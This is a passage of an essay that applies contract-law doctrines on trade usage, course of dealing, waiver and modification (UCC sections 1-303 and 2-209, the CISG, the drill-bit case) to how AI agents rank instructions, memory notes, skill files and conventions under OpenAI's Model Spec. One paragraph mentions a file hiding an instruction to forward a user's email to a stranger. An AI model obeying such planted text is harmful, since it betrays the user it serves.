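Eyal Zamir, a legal scholar at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, makes the most radical challenge in *The Inverted Hierarchy of Contract Interpretation and Supplementation* (1997). He begins with the conventional picture, which has six layers: the Code's four sources, then the law's default rules, then general standards of reasonableness. In this picture, a judge starts at the top and turns to the next layer only after exhausting the one above, and the higher layer prevails in any conflict. Under a rival theory, inspired by the Code's chief drafter Karl Llewellyn, the judge can consider the first four layers together as the "bargain in fact". The higher source still prevails in a conflict, so this theory is close to the scheme of section 1-303.

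Zamir argues that there is a hierarchy "to some extent", but in the reverse order. On this view, reasonableness and good faith, default rules and trade usage come first, and the parties' particular words and conduct matter less than lawyers suppose. Applied rigidly to the apple contract, this would put the trade's Wednesday deadline above the written deadline of noon on Monday. The thesis is more plausible as a claim about where judges start and how much it takes to move them. Zamir defends the thesis with claims about what courts do, how contracting parties behave and which order is ethically better.

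On this view, courts' doctrines and decisions fit the inverted order better than the conventional one. The asphalt case is a likely example, because a trade practice there limited a written price. The Restatement gives another, in which a manufacturer agrees to pay a royalty of 50 cents per 1,000 feet of pipe "for an output of 5,000,000 or less feet per year" and 30 cents per 1,000 feet for an output above that. Under a literal reading, the manufacturer owes $2,000 for making four million feet but only $1,800 for making six million. The drafters apply the lower rate only to the excess, which makes the royalty on six million feet $2,800. They choose this meaning because the literal result is unreasonable, before any ranking of terms comes into play.

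The best reply is that a judge can consider reasonableness first without ranking it first. In the royalty example, reasonableness is a clue to what the parties meant. If they had written that the lower rate applied to the whole output even if the total payment fell, that clue would have carried no weight, and the drafters insist that parties are free to make agreements that seem unreasonable to others. The conventional picture combines the order in which judges consult sources with the order in which sources prevail when they conflict. Zamir has a strong case against the first, but many of the decisions that support his case leave the second intact.

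Schwartz and Scott's survey of the states also poses a problem for Zamir. They count 38 states whose courts follow a textualist approach and only nine whose courts follow a contextualist one, with the rest unclear. But this is evidence of the rules that courts announce, and Zamir's claim is partly that their practice differs. In *Contract Interpretation*, Zamir (2020) similarly argues that the text-centred theory of Alex Stein, an Israeli Supreme Court justice, did not match the way he applied it.

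The claim about parties is that they largely follow the inverted order in practice. This is well supported where one side writes the form. Korobkin, drawing on research into decision-making, argues that buyers normally consider only a few features of a product when deciding what to pay for it. If the contract terms are not among those features, sellers have an incentive to write terms that favour themselves, whether or not the terms are efficient. A buyer in that position relies on the deal being a normal one, so it would be odd to treat a clause the buyer never read as the strongest evidence of what the buyer agreed to.

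Negotiated contracts between firms are different. Schwartz and Scott argue that sophisticated parties spend money to put obligations in written, unconditional form so that they can insist on their rights later. They can still cooperate day to day, as the software company did when it was lenient in practice but wanted a strict licence to fall back on. Zamir's claim and the reply to it may both be right about different contracts, which is a reason to doubt that one order suits all of them.

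Courts may also be bad at identifying the practices that parties follow. *Custom in the Courts* studied the trade usage cases decided under the Code from 1970 to 2007. It found that parties typically did not prove usage with objective evidence, although defenders of using custom had assumed that they would and that this would limit mistakes. If so, courts that ranked usage above express terms would often be relying on a poorly supported account of usage. This weakens the case for building a legal rule on Zamir's description of how people behave, though it doesn't refute the description itself.

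The ethical claim rests on fairness in exchange, redistribution and paternalism (protecting people from their own bad bargains). Zamir also argues that the inverted order would better serve the parties' actual intentions and economic efficiency, so a reader who rejects paternalism could still accept the conclusion.

On fairness, the Restatement has a good answer, which is that a court should deal with an unconscionable term "directly rather than by spurious interpretation". A judge who strikes out an oppressive clause has to explain what is wrong with it, whereas interpreting it away lets the judge avoid that question and leaves the next customer facing the same form.

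The masked-contract experiment partly supports Zamir on the parties' intentions, since general expectations accounted for most of the models' success. But the models had to predict a term that was missing. When the parties have written the term, a court that starts from the usual one is most likely to misread those who took the trouble to write something different, and Goetz and Scott thought the law already burdened them.

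There may be too few default rules to support Zamir's efficiency argument. According to Schwartz and Scott, in *The Common Law of Contract and the Default Rule Project*, courts developed only a small set of these rules over several centuries. The surviving rules, such as measuring damages by the difference between the contract price and the market price, work in almost any context, so they would be of little help in deciding when a truck of apples should arrive.

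Bagchi (2019) defends the more modest position that courts should always use standard market terms as a benchmark when a contract's language is ambiguous. This keeps Zamir's insight that judges should begin with the ordinary deal, but still lets parties depart from it with clear words.

### A sales treaty without the ranking

The United Nations Convention on Contracts for the International Sale of Goods (CISG) does not rank express terms, course of performance, course of dealing and trade usage in a fixed order. It took effect in 1988 and normally governs commercial sales between firms in different member countries, unless they exclude it. The United States is a member, so American courts apply the treaty to such sales in place of the Code. Section 1-303 would apply if a grower in Washington State sold apples to a wholesaler in Seattle, but the treaty would apply if the wholesaler were in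 Vancouver, British Columbia.

Article 6 of the treaty lets the parties depart from almost any of its provisions. Under article 8, a court interprets a party's statements according to that party's intent if the other party knew that intent or could not have been unaware of it. Otherwise, the court interprets them as a reasonable person would have understood them. The court must consider all relevant circumstances, including negotiations, practices between the parties, usages and later conduct. Article 9 binds the parties to usages they have agreed to and to practices they have established between themselves. "Unless otherwise agreed", it also binds them to a usage that they knew or ought to have known, if parties to the same type of contract widely know and regularly observe it in international trade.

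None of these articles ranks the sources. Johnson, in *The Hierarchy That Wasn't There*, argues that American judges have read the Code's order into the treaty out of habit. The main example is a 2006 decision of the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court. Treibacher, an Austrian company, had agreed to supply an American buyer with fixed quantities of a hard metal powder "to consignment". The buyer stopped taking deliveries and offered evidence that, in the trade, "consignment" meant a buyer did not have to pay for material until it withdrew the material for use. Treibacher relied on how the two firms had behaved, and won. On appeal, the court said that the meaning parties give a term in their course of dealing prevails over a conflicting trade usage.

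Johnson accepts the result but rejects the rule. The trial judge had considered conflicting testimony about the usage, along with the documents and the parties' conduct, and found as a fact that both firms meant the buyer to take the full quantity, so no automatic ranking was necessary. Johnson would have courts identify any usage the parties agreed to, any practice they established and any usage that article 9 implies. If these conflict with each other or with the written terms, the court should ask which one the parties intended to prevail.

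Johnson invents an example where this might matter. An American car-parts supplier orders six packaging systems from a Spanish manufacturer under three written agreements that do not mention testing. By custom, buyers test such systems before shipment, at the seller's factory and expense, and again after installation. For the first four systems, the buyer tests only after installation. The fourth proves defective, and the buyer demands factory tests for the last two. Under the Eleventh Circuit's approach, the buyer's conduct with the first four systems would defeat the custom. Johnson thinks a court applying the treaty could find that the buyer had merely chosen not to use its right on those occasions.

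The example is a weaker objection to the Code than it first appears. A court applying section 1-303 must also look for a consistent reading, and skipping a test four times is consistent with having a right to it. The Code's drafters also preferred to treat ambiguous conduct as a waiver where that was needed to keep commercial contracts flexible. The example is a stronger objection to how some judges use the ranking, because they apply it without first looking for a consistent reading.

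Some scholars find a partial ranking in the treaty. Franco Ferrari, whom Johnson cites, argues that an established practice should prevail over an implied usage, because parties who establish a practice have "otherwise agreed". Johnson sees merit in this argument but denies that it always holds, since two firms can develop a practice without agreeing to anything.

Johnson also concedes that a written contract may be the best evidence of what the parties intended. In many disputes, then, the same party will win under the treaty and the Code. If the Vancouver contract requires delivery "by noon each Monday", those words are a fairly clear agreement to exclude a custom of delivering by Wednesday. The results are more likely to differ if emails from the negotiations show that both firms understood noon as a target. A court must consider those emails under article 8, and a shared understanding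 can prevail over the apparent meaning of the writing. The Code's parol evidence rule could keep the emails out.

Section 1-303 is therefore one choice among several, both for courts and for anyone who borrows it for AI instructions. Because contracts rest on consent, parties need a way to exclude a custom they dislike, and the treaty's words "unless otherwise agreed" give them one. That doesn't require a rule that settles every conflict between words, conduct and custom in advance. The fixed order adds predictability, but it sometimes ranks weaker evidence above stronger evidence.

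It is hard to judge how serious that drawback is. Katz (2004) notes that international traders and tribunals widely use trade usage and similar contextual standards, and argues that this makes sense when all the costs and benefits of an interpretive method are counted. That suggests commerce can work without a strict preference for text. But American courts offer little direct comparison, because some of them have applied the Code's order under the treaty too. According to Johnson, a federal court in New York still assumed in 2011 that the treaty contained that order.

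## How can later conduct change a term that outranks it?

Under the ranking, the grower's ninth truck is late at 3 p.m., but subsection (f) of section 1-303 lets the grower argue that the noon deadline no longer applied. In the New York State Senate's text, a course of performance is relevant to show a waiver or modification of any term that conflicts with it. A waiver gives up the right to insist on a term, sometimes only temporarily, while a modification is a lasting change that the parties agree to. A court that applies the ranking must therefore also ask whether the wholesaler waived the noon deadline or agreed to change it.

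Subsection (f) mentions only course of performance, probably because earlier dealings and trade usage come before the contract and so cannot show that someone later gave up a right under it.

### What eight silent acceptances might mean

The wholesaler's silence could show that both firms used "by noon" loosely from the start and the grower was never late. The drafters encouraged this use of conduct. In a comment that Open Casebook reprints, they call actual performance the best indication of what the parties intended their record to mean. If so, the wholesaler has nothing to take back, because it never had a right to noon deliveries. It can get one only if the grower agrees.

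The wholesaler's silence could instead be a waiver. On this reading, the contract did require delivery by noon, and the wholesaler did not object when the grower was three hours late eight times. The wholesaler has given up its complaint about those deliveries, but it can usually insist on noon again if it gives fair warning.

Or the two firms may have changed the deadline to 3 p.m. for the rest of the contract. Benoliel (2019), in *The Course of Performance Doctrine in Commercial Contracts*, borrows an example of a gardener who agrees to mow a client's lawn every Saturday but mows on Sundays throughout July, without complaint. If this conduct modified the contract, the client must now accept Sunday mowing. Only a further agreement can undo a modification, so the client cannot go back to Saturdays without the gardener's consent.

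The wholesaler can restore the noon deadline for the next delivery on its own only if its silence was a waiver. If the term was always meant loosely, or if the parties modified it, the wholesaler is bound to 3 p.m. These two cases differ for past deliveries, because a modification does not by itself excuse deliveries that were late before the parties agreed to it. A modification must also satisfy any requirement that changes be in writing, which does not apply to an argument about what the words always meant.

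Conduct often fits more than one of these readings, and the drafters prefer to treat it as a waiver when in doubt. Their comments on former section 2-208, which the Hawaii State Legislature prints, tie this preference to the right to reinstate a waived term and to the need to prevent surprise or hardship. In the apple contract, waiver protects the grower from a claim over the eight deliveries that the wholesaler accepted without objection, while letting the wholesaler reinstate its deadline for the rest of the season.

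Shell relied on this preference in the Hawaiian asphalt case, arguing that its two earlier grants of price protection were waivers, which would have left it free to charge the new price in 1974. The Ninth Circuit held that a jury could reasonably find the acts unambiguous, and therefore evidence of what Shell understood the price term to mean. Shell also cited the drafters' comment that a single occasion is not a course of performance. But Shell had given price protection both times the question had come up before, so there was little doubt for the preference to resolve.

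Because of the comment on single occasions, one late truck could not support the grower's argument under subsection (f). An AI agent that treats one permission as a lasting one makes the mistake this comment is meant to prevent. The drafters noted, however, that under other sections a buyer's rights can suffer on one occasion, for example if the buyer accepts goods and stays silent or fails to specify a defect, so a single acceptance may still weaken the wholesaler's position.

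### How section 2-209 regulates changes

Subsection (f) is subject to section 2-209, which governs changes to sales contracts. The New York State Senate's *Modification, Rescission and Waiver* (2025) sets out the five subsections of 2-209.

Under subsection (1), an agreement to modify a contract needs no consideration, so neither side has to give anything in return for the change. Older law did require consideration, largely because of disputes with sailors, as Snyder (1999) recounts in *The Law of Contract and the Concept of Change*. In a 1902 case, seamen signed on in San Francisco for the Alaskan salmon season. Once in Alaska, they refused to work without higher wages, and the boss agreed to the raise. The company later refused to pay the extra, and the court ruled for the company because the men had promised only the work they already owed.

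The old rule prevented a holdup in that case, but it also blocked harmless changes. Snyder imagines a sale of 100,000 bushels of wheat at $2.50 a bushel, due on 1 September. In August the seller needs another month and the buyer agrees. The market price then falls, and on 3 September the buyer declares a breach to buy more cheaply elsewhere. The seller gave nothing for the extension, so the old rule would let the buyer out of the contract.

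The Code's drafters replaced this requirement with a test of good faith. In comments that the Hawaii State Legislature reprints, they wrote that a party cannot enforce a modification it extorted without a legitimate commercial reason. A market shift that makes the party lose money on the contract may be such a reason, even if it would not excuse the party from performing.

Subsection (2) lets the parties agree, in a signed contract, that only a signed writing can change it. Since June 2026, New York's version has also allowed for other signed records. If a merchant puts such a clause in a form for a consumer, the consumer must sign the clause separately. The drafters wanted to protect firms against false claims of oral changes.

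Even without such a clause, subsection (3) may require a signature. It applies the statute of frauds to the contract as modified, and the drafters' comment says that a modification for the future needs at least a signed memo if the price is $500 or more. One week's apples, at $20 a crate, cost $10,000, which is well above that threshold. Courts and scholars have had trouble with this subsection, and Snyder reports that a study group appointed by the Code's Permanent Editorial Board recommended deleting it.

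Subsection (4) softens both requirements. An attempted modification that fails for lack of a signature "can operate as a waiver". The drafters explained that a signed-writing clause should not otherwise limit the legal effect of what the parties later do.

Subsection (5) lets a party retract a waiver for the part of the contract still to be performed. The other side must receive reasonable notice that strict performance will be required. The retraction fails if it would be unjust because the other side has materially changed its position in reliance on the waiver.

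### A disagreement over drill bits

Subsections (2) and (4) are in tension. If every unwritten change that fails as a modification counts as a waiver, a signed-writing clause protects neither party. In the Seventh Circuit case *Wisconsin Knife Works v. National Metal Crafters* (1986), Judges Richard Posner and Frank Easterbrook disagreed about how to reconcile the two subsections.

In 1981 Wisconsin Knife Works ordered more than 281,000 metal blanks from National Metal Crafters to make spade bits, a kind of drill bit, for its parent company, Black & Decker. The order forms required any modification of the contract to be in a signed writing. The blanks were due that October and November. National missed the dates, but Wisconsin neither cancelled nor claimed damages, and in July 1982 it placed new orders, which were later rescinded. In January 1983, after National had delivered 144,000 blanks,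 Wisconsin ended the contract and then sued over the late deliveries. A jury found that the parties had modified the contract.

Posner, writing for the majority, held that the jury should not have considered modification, since nobody had signed a change to the dates. National could still argue waiver, but only if it had incurred costs because it reasonably believed that late delivery was acceptable. Without this requirement, a seller could defeat a signed-writing clause merely by testifying to a conversation. A seller that has spent money because of the conversation is more believable. The majority sent the case back to the trial court to consider whether National had relied in this way.

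Easterbrook dissented, arguing that in ordinary legal usage a waiver is the intentional giving up of a known right, whatever the other side does in response. Under subsection (5), reliance already prevents a waiver from being retracted, so if a waiver also needed reliance to count, there would be hardly any left to retract. Posner replied that subsection (5) also covers signed waivers, but Easterbrook pointed out that a signed waiver would already be a valid modification.

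Easterbrook has the better reading of the text. Posner's concern about invented conversations is serious, but it has less force where the evidence is conduct because, as Easterbrook observed, months of late deliveries accepted without protest are harder to fabricate. Easterbrook also thought the disagreement would seldom affect the outcome, because when a buyer tells a maker of custom parts to take its time, the maker will almost always rely on that to some extent.

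Easterbrook's dissent also shows how the remedy can depend on which reading of the parties' conduct a court accepts. The buyer said it had waited only to limit its losses, because National, though slow, had a head start on any replacement. If so, the buyer had waived nothing and could claim damages. If it had waived the deadline and withdrawn the waiver in January 1983, it could cancel but could not recover for the delay, and neither firm would owe the other damages. National said the parties had revised the whole arrangement and agreed a new schedule running to April 1983. In that case the buyer broke the contract by cancelling and owed National its lost profits. Easterbrook thought the signed-writing clause ruled out National's account and the jury's verdict ruled out the buyer's, which left waiver.

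A buyer can accept a late delivery without giving up anything. A wholesaler may take apples at 3 p.m. only because its shops would otherwise have none. It can protect itself by saying so, because an objection stops a course of performance from forming. Section 1-308 of the Code, in the text of the Permanent Editorial Board for the Uniform Commercial Code, separately covers accepting performance while reserving one's rights.

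### The wholesaler asks for noon again

Suppose instead that the wholesaler emails the grower on the Wednesday before the ninth delivery to say that it will insist on noon from now on. The truck arrives at 3 p.m. anyway.

If "by noon" always included 3 p.m., the truck is on time, the email changes nothing, and the wholesaler would break the contract by turning the truck away. But the grower will struggle to prove this meaning without evidence that the firms or their trade used the phrase that loosely.

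If the wholesaler waived the deadline, it cannot complain about the first eight deliveries. Whether the ninth is late depends on how much notice the wholesaler gave. Five days is probably enough if the grower only has to load the truck earlier. A phone call at 11 a.m. on Monday, with the truck already on the road, would not be enough.

Suppose the grower had relied on the afternoon slot by giving up its morning truck and taking a season-long lease on one that is free only after midday. Retracting the waiver could then be unjust, and a court might hold the wholesaler to 3 p.m. at least until the grower could get out of the lease. The lease would matter even more if the contract had a signed-writing clause, because a court following Posner would want evidence of such reliance before it found any waiver. Without the lease, the grower might then have to pay for the first eight late deliveries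 too, though Easterbrook would excuse those eight either way.

If the firms modified the contract, 3 p.m. is the deadline and the email is only a proposal to change it back, which the grower may refuse. But eight silent acceptances are weak evidence of a permanent change, because people put up with lateness for many reasons and rarely mean to agree never to object again. A message from the wholesaler in the third week saying "let's make it three o'clock from now on" would be much better evidence and, if signed, might also satisfy the writing requirement. If the contract has a signed-writing clause and there is no such message, the grower has to rely on waiver instead.

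Many contracts also contain an anti-waiver clause, saying that a party's leniency does not waive any term. If the apple contract has one, a court that enforces it as written will find the ninth truck late even if the wholesaler gave no notice, and will let the wholesaler claim for the first eight too. A court that dislikes this result can reason that the anti-waiver clause is a term like any other, so the wholesaler's conduct waived it along with the deadline. That reasoning goes too far, because no wording could then let a party be lenient without putting its rights at risk.

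Clauses that forbid oral waivers have "starkly divided the courts", according to Snyder. After examining several decades of cases, Snyder concluded that courts could not realistically be expected to uphold clauses restricting changes to a contract against a party that had reasonably and materially relied on such a change. Under Snyder's proposed statute, courts would generally enforce these clauses, except against a party that had relied in this way. Similarly, under the international sales treaty, a party can lose the benefit of a signed-writing clause to the extent that the other party has relied on the first party's conduct.

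On this compromise, the noon deadline still applies if the grower merely fell into the habit of arriving late, but the anti-waiver clause may well fail if the grower leased the afternoon truck because the wholesaler seemed content. The clause has no effect on an argument about meaning, because a grower who says that "by noon" always included 3 p.m. is not claiming that the wholesaler waived the deadline.

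### Should leniency count once the relationship is over?

Judge Edenfield thought a firm should be able to overlook a breach without losing its rights. The legal scholar Lisa Bernstein made a similar argument in *Merchant Law in a Merchant Court* (1996), after studying the National Grain and Feed Association, a trade body that began arbitrating disputes in 1896. Its arbitrators are experts in the grain business, so the usual worry that judges will misunderstand commercial practice hardly applies. Yet they do not let trade usage, earlier dealings or course of performance vary a written term.

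Bernstein explains this by distinguishing two sets of norms. While firms expect to keep dealing with each other, they follow relationship-preserving norms, such as accepting a late truck without complaint. Once the relationship has broken down, which Bernstein calls an end-game situation, they may want an outsider to apply the strict terms they wrote. A court that uses the parties' conduct to decide an end-game dispute is applying relationship-preserving norms to a relationship that has ended.

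Firms that foresee losing a term by not enforcing it will be less flexible. A wholesaler that could lose its deadline by staying quiet has a reason to complain about each late Monday delivery, even if it does not mind the delay. Bernstein also rejects the drafters' assumption that performance is the best guide to what a term means. The wholesaler can write "noon", mean noon, and still accept deliveries at 3 p.m., because it wants a deadline it can rely on in court without having to insist on it in everyday business.

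Some evidence suggests that disputes do arise at this late stage. In a separate study of the cotton trade, Bernstein found that in a significant percentage of the cases reaching one arbitration board, the parties apparently did not intend to deal with each other again. Textile mills surveyed in 1997 described arbitration as something to try when all else had failed. These findings support the distinction between the two situations, but they do not show whether the firms wanted strict terms in the second.

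Benoliel offers more direct evidence of what firms want. Of 1,550 commercial contracts disclosed to the US Securities and Exchange Commission, 80.06 per cent required any modification to be in writing. These contracts were also more likely to contain related clauses, including anti-waiver clauses. Benoliel takes this as a sign that the parties did not add the clauses at random, but lawyers who copy standard clauses in blocks would produce the same pattern. The finding also concerns sophisticated parties, who are the most likely to have lawyers, so it is weaker evidence of what a grower and a wholesaler using an old form want.

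Section 2-209 answers part of Bernstein's objection. A wholesaler that tolerates late deliveries can no longer complain about them, but it can restore the deadline for later ones by giving notice, so it gives up fairly little while the contract continues. It gives up more once the contract ends, when a restored deadline is useless because no deliveries remain. The wholesaler then wants compensation for the earlier lateness or a ground for having cancelled, and the waiver can deprive it of both.

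Strict enforcement at the end also has dangers, as the drill-bit case illustrates. National presented evidence that the buyer cancelled because it could not make spade bits at a price Black & Decker would accept, not because delivery was late. If so, the buyer was using the missed dates to get out of a bad venture after letting National work past them for more than a year. A seller in that position may have bought materials or turned down other work because the buyer seemed content to wait.

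This is why many scholars would protect reliance even against clear contract language. Hillman (1988) linked criticism of signed-writing clauses to modern contract law's effort to support how businesses actually operate. Someone who shares Bernstein's view can reply that relying on leniency is unreasonable if the contract says that leniency waives nothing, and that the grower could have asked for a signed change before leasing the truck. That is a fair answer to an experienced grain merchant, who knows the rules, but a poor one to a grower who asked about the lease and heard from the wholesaler's manager that nobody cared about noon.

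The Code's defenders also question how widely the grain study applies. Gillette (2004) summarises their position as being that Bernstein showed at most that using custom is the worse strategy under some conditions. Conditions in the grain trade are unusual, since the Association publishes detailed trade rules and can expel a member who ignores an award. Bernstein herself considers why strict arbitration suits that trade particularly well.

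Firms outside such a system cannot safely rely on a clause to preserve their rights while they act as if it did not exist. The law firm Benesch warns that once parties start performing on different terms, such as a changed price or delivery schedule, a court may find that they have modified the contract despite a clause requiring changes to be in writing. When the first truck arrives late, the wholesaler would do better to send a short message accepting the apples and saying that the noon deadline still applies next week.

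## What plays the part of each source when the instructed party is an AI?

Each of the Code's four sources has a rough counterpart in what an AI can learn about its principal's wishes. An explicit instruction about the current task is closest to an express term. The principal's corrections and acceptances during that task resemble a course of performance, and the principal's conduct in earlier sessions resembles a course of dealing. A domain convention, meaning the usual practice of a field, profession, organisation or codebase, corresponds to a usage of trade.

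In the coding example, the request for tests is the express term, the ten earlier sessions without tests are the course of dealing, and the codebase's pattern of testing only some functions is the trade usage. There is no course of performance yet. One would start to form if the assistant handed over several untested functions today and the user read them and asked for the next one without objecting.

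The comparison is weakest where contract law protects a party that has relied on the other. Much of the law on waiver exists to protect people like the grower who leased an afternoon truck. A contract is a bargain between two sides with their own interests, while an instruction to an AI is closer to an order from an employer. If a user accepted untested code for ten sessions and now wants tests, the assistant loses nothing by complying at once. The user doesn't have to give it notice or get its consent.

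Shared memory is also less reliable when one party is an AI. Two firms almost certainly know about their own past dealings, but an AI without agent memory has no record of earlier sessions, and the user of an AI with memory may not know what it has stored. Often only one side can look up the earlier sessions, so they are a poor basis for a common understanding.

### Instructions that outlive the task

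Only some of the evidence in an agent's memory resembles a course of dealing. Suppose a coding assistant's notes from March include the line "always write tests". If the user typed that line and meant it for later tasks, it is a standing instruction. Its closest legal counterpart is a master agreement, which two firms sign once to govern all their later orders. The instruction is an old express term, and under the Code's order it prevails over the user's habit of accepting untested code, unless the habit amounts to a waiver.

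If today's request contradicts the note, the four-part ranking doesn't help, because both are express instructions from the same person. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public description of how its models should behave, includes a chain of command in which a later instruction supersedes an earlier one from the same level of authority. That is usually right, although an old, specific instruction ("never publish on a Friday") may well still apply after a new, general one ("publish this when it's ready").

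Illingworth (2026), in *Your AI Is Still Obeying a Rule You Forgot*, gives a real example of an instruction that outlasted its purpose. He had told a research tool to bring back only peer-reviewed work. Much of the best material on AI in education then began to appear as preprints and company white papers, and the tool left it out for months. Because the instruction was an express term, it stayed in force until Illingworth read the file containing it. If the tool had treated the instruction as evidence of a habit, it might have revised it as the field changed.

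The assistant may also have written a note itself, such as "user prefers no tests", after the user accepted untested code. The note reads like an instruction but records only an inference from conduct. *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that, under the October 2026 version of the Model Spec, models should distinguish what a user said from what the model inferred. A model can do that in a later session only if the note preserves the difference, so a better note would be: "User accepted untested code ten times and never commented on it."

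If a developer supplies a skill file, which tells an agent how to carry out a kind of task, and tells the agent to follow it, the file is part of the developer's express terms. It is easy to mistake for custom because it describes how people usually do the work. If it sets out the practice of a profession, it is closer to a written trade code, whose meaning the Code treats as a question of law. An agent that classed the file as mere custom would rank it below the user's past conduct, and ten sessions of tolerated shortcuts could then override a written procedure. Developers can also rewrite a skill file whenever they like, whereas a trade usage changes only when the trade does. OpenAI's *Rethinking skills and prompts for GPT-6 Astra* urges developers to revisit skill descriptions to avoid overloading the model.

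An agent also has to consider where a file came from. In the 2025 Model Spec, text a model finds in files or web pages has no authority by default. But a user who asks a coding assistant to add a feature implicitly delegates some authority to the project's README file and to AGENTS.md, a file of directions for coding agents. OpenAI considered an AGENTS.md file in the working directory more trustworthy than a stray text file in a downloads folder, and considered a random web page not trustworthy at all.

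Courts have less reason to distrust a trade usage than an AI has to distrust a file it reads. A practice that a whole trade follows is hard to fake, but anyone can write a file in a minute and hide in it an instruction to forward the user's email to a stranger.

### Silence about work nobody saw

The wholesaler's silence counted against it because the wholesaler saw each truck arrive at 3 p.m. A user who reads "Done, all checks pass" and never opens the code has not seen that the tests are missing, so the user's silence is not acquiescence. Silence in the ten earlier sessions is not acquiescence either if the user never looked at the code.

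An approval can be nearly as uninformative as silence. OpenAI warned in 2025 that asking users to confirm every trivial action could train them to confirm everything automatically. Some coding tools have a setting that applies changes without asking. Turning it on shows that the user trusts the tool with ordinary edits, not that they have accepted any particular one.

A user's silence is stronger evidence of acceptance if the agent has reported the point it wants to rely on. If the agent writes "I did not add tests for the three helper functions" at the end of each session, and the user keeps accepting the work, the user's conduct begins to count as knowing acceptance. That conduct is evidence only about that user, not about a colleague who runs the next session.

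Conventions are also harder to rely on because agents now write much of the code whose conventions they follow. If an agent left out tests in ten sessions, the codebase may contain hundreds of untested functions, and in the eleventh session the agent may take this for house style. A pattern that one agent produced and nobody reviewed is not independent evidence of what programmers expect.

### More than one principal

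Section 1-303 applies to disputes between two parties to one agreement. An AI may have instructions on the same point from the company that trained it, a developer who built it into a product and a user. It therefore needs a ranking of the parties instructing it as well as a ranking of the types of evidence, and the two rankings can conflict.

In a simple case from the 2025 Model Spec, a developer sets up a model to give recipes and culinary advice in a recipe app, and a user asks for the latest sports news. The developer's instructions don't mention sport and the user's request is explicit, but OpenAI wanted the model to decline politely because the request went against the spirit of those instructions. Here an implied term overrides an express one, which the Code would not allow between a buyer and a seller. A model that followed only the Code's order would give the user the news. Declining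 makes sense because the implied term comes from the developer, who decides what the app is for, while the express one comes from the user.

### An instruction and a convention that agree

An AI that follows the consistency rule will often need neither order. Suppose the user's code calculates invoices. One function, which other programs call, returns the total due. It relies on three helper functions that nothing else uses. One turns text such as "1,200" into a number, another takes 10 per cent off orders above £5,000, and the last rounds to the nearest penny. The user asks for a test for every function. The codebase's convention is that tests call only the functions other programs call, so that programmers can rewrite the helpers without rewriting the tests.

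The instruction and the convention seem to conflict, since the user's words cover the helpers. The assistant writes four tests, all of which call the invoice function:

- An order of "1,200" should come to £1,200.00. The test fails if the first helper mishandles the comma.
- An order of "6000" should come to £5,400.00, which checks the discount.
- An order of "10.006" should come to £10.01, which checks the rounding.
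- Orders of "200" and "300" should together come to £500.00, which checks that the invoice function adds them up.

The assistant then breaks each helper on purpose and confirms that the matching test fails. Every function now has a test, and no test calls a helper directly. The ten earlier sessions don't rule out the tests, because a user who accepted code without tests may still be glad to have some.

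The four tests narrow neither the instruction nor the convention. The assistant could have reconciled the two more easily by reading "every function" as "every function that other programs call", but that would have narrowed the instruction to fit the convention, which is what critics accused the lenient courts of doing to price and quantity terms.

When an instruction has two readings, the assistant has not acted yet, so it can look for an action that would be right on either one and ask the user if it finds none. A judge rarely has this option, because the judge must decide after the fact, for example whether a truck that has already arrived was late. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* that the current Spec similarly advises covering all the plausible readings of an ambiguous request where possible.

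This approach fails if one helper handles an error that the invoice function can never trigger, because the assistant must then either test that helper directly or leave it untested. Under the Code's ranking, it writes the direct test, because the user asked for tests of every function. It can note that this test departs from the codebase's usual style.

### OpenAI's chain of command

The 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec ranks instructions mainly by who gave them. Root rules come only from the Model Spec itself, and nobody can override them. Below them are system instructions from OpenAI, then developers' instructions, then users', and finally guidelines, which are OpenAI's weakest defaults. OpenAI reorganised the document on 29 October 2026 around five values, beginning with faithfulness to human intent, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values*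 (2026). Mowshowitz compared the two versions and found the chain of command fundamentally unchanged.

One rule in the new version comes close to section 1-303, which ranks express terms above conduct. As Cornelißen reports it, preferences that a model infers from context must never override explicit instructions at the same level or a higher one. An explicit request for tests, from either the user or the developer, therefore prevails over the user's habit of accepting code without them. The rule does not stop a higher level's implied preferences from overriding a lower level's explicit instructions. This is consistent with the recipe app, where the developer's implied wishes prevailed over the user's plain request.

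The Code also ranks the remaining sources against each other. The 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec says that "contextual cues, background knowledge, or user history" can displace a guideline, but not which of them matters most. If a user's past sessions conflicted with the convention of the codebase, the Code would favour the past sessions, while a model following OpenAI's list would have to use its judgment.

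The 2026 version has a new section on context and memory, and some of its guidance resembles contract law. A model should not treat a request made in one setting as a lasting preference unless the user says so, much as one occasion does not make a course of performance. Cornelißen describes an example in which an agent pays a user's bills automatically but checks with them first if the bank details on a bill have changed. The earlier payments are good evidence of what the user wants done with ordinary bills, but not with a bill that might be a fraud.

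Other parts have no equivalent in section 1-303. OpenAI tells models not to use context "merely because it is available", and to weigh its usefulness against the risk that it is out of date, misunderstood or unsuitable for the audience. For example, if a user has told the model about her pregnancy, the model must not reveal it in a draft to her colleagues. A court applying the Code asks whether past dealings help to explain the agreement and has no reason to consider whether relying on them would embarrass someone.

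### Defaults that habit cannot change

The Code's default rules give way to all four sources, and OpenAI's guidelines work in much the same way. In the 2025 version, a user who asks the model to talk like a realistic pirate implicitly overrides the guideline against swearing. OpenAI departs further from the Code with some defaults that it places at the user level. These give way only to explicit words, so in practice they rank above past conduct and everything else except an express instruction. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, reports that most of the rules in the new version are still defaults that users and developers can change.

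The difference matters most for actions that are hard to undo. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI has moved its principle on controlling side effects from the root level to the user level, so users can now override it, but only explicitly. Suppose an agent has tidied a user's folders five times, deleting old files without keeping copies, and the user has never complained. Under the Code, if the user knew about the deletions, the five acceptances could be a course of performance and might show a waiver. Under the Model Spec, the agent should still take care to avoid irreversible losses until the user says copies are unnecessary.

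The 2025 version was stricter still about an agent's scope of autonomy, meaning the sub-goals, costs and side effects that the user and the agent have agreed on. The agent had to stay within that scope unless the original user or developer explicitly approved a change, even if exceeding it seemed to be in the user's interest. Every scope also had to include a time limit, after which the agent would stop until someone confirmed a new one. This resembles a contract with both a signed-writing clause and an anti-waiver clause, under which tolerating a departure from the terms never counts as permitting it.

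Such clauses can be unfair to a party that has relied on the other's leniency, but an agent suffers no comparable loss by asking for permission again. The user bears the burden of answering, and may stop reading the questions if there are too many.

### Anthropic's balancing approach

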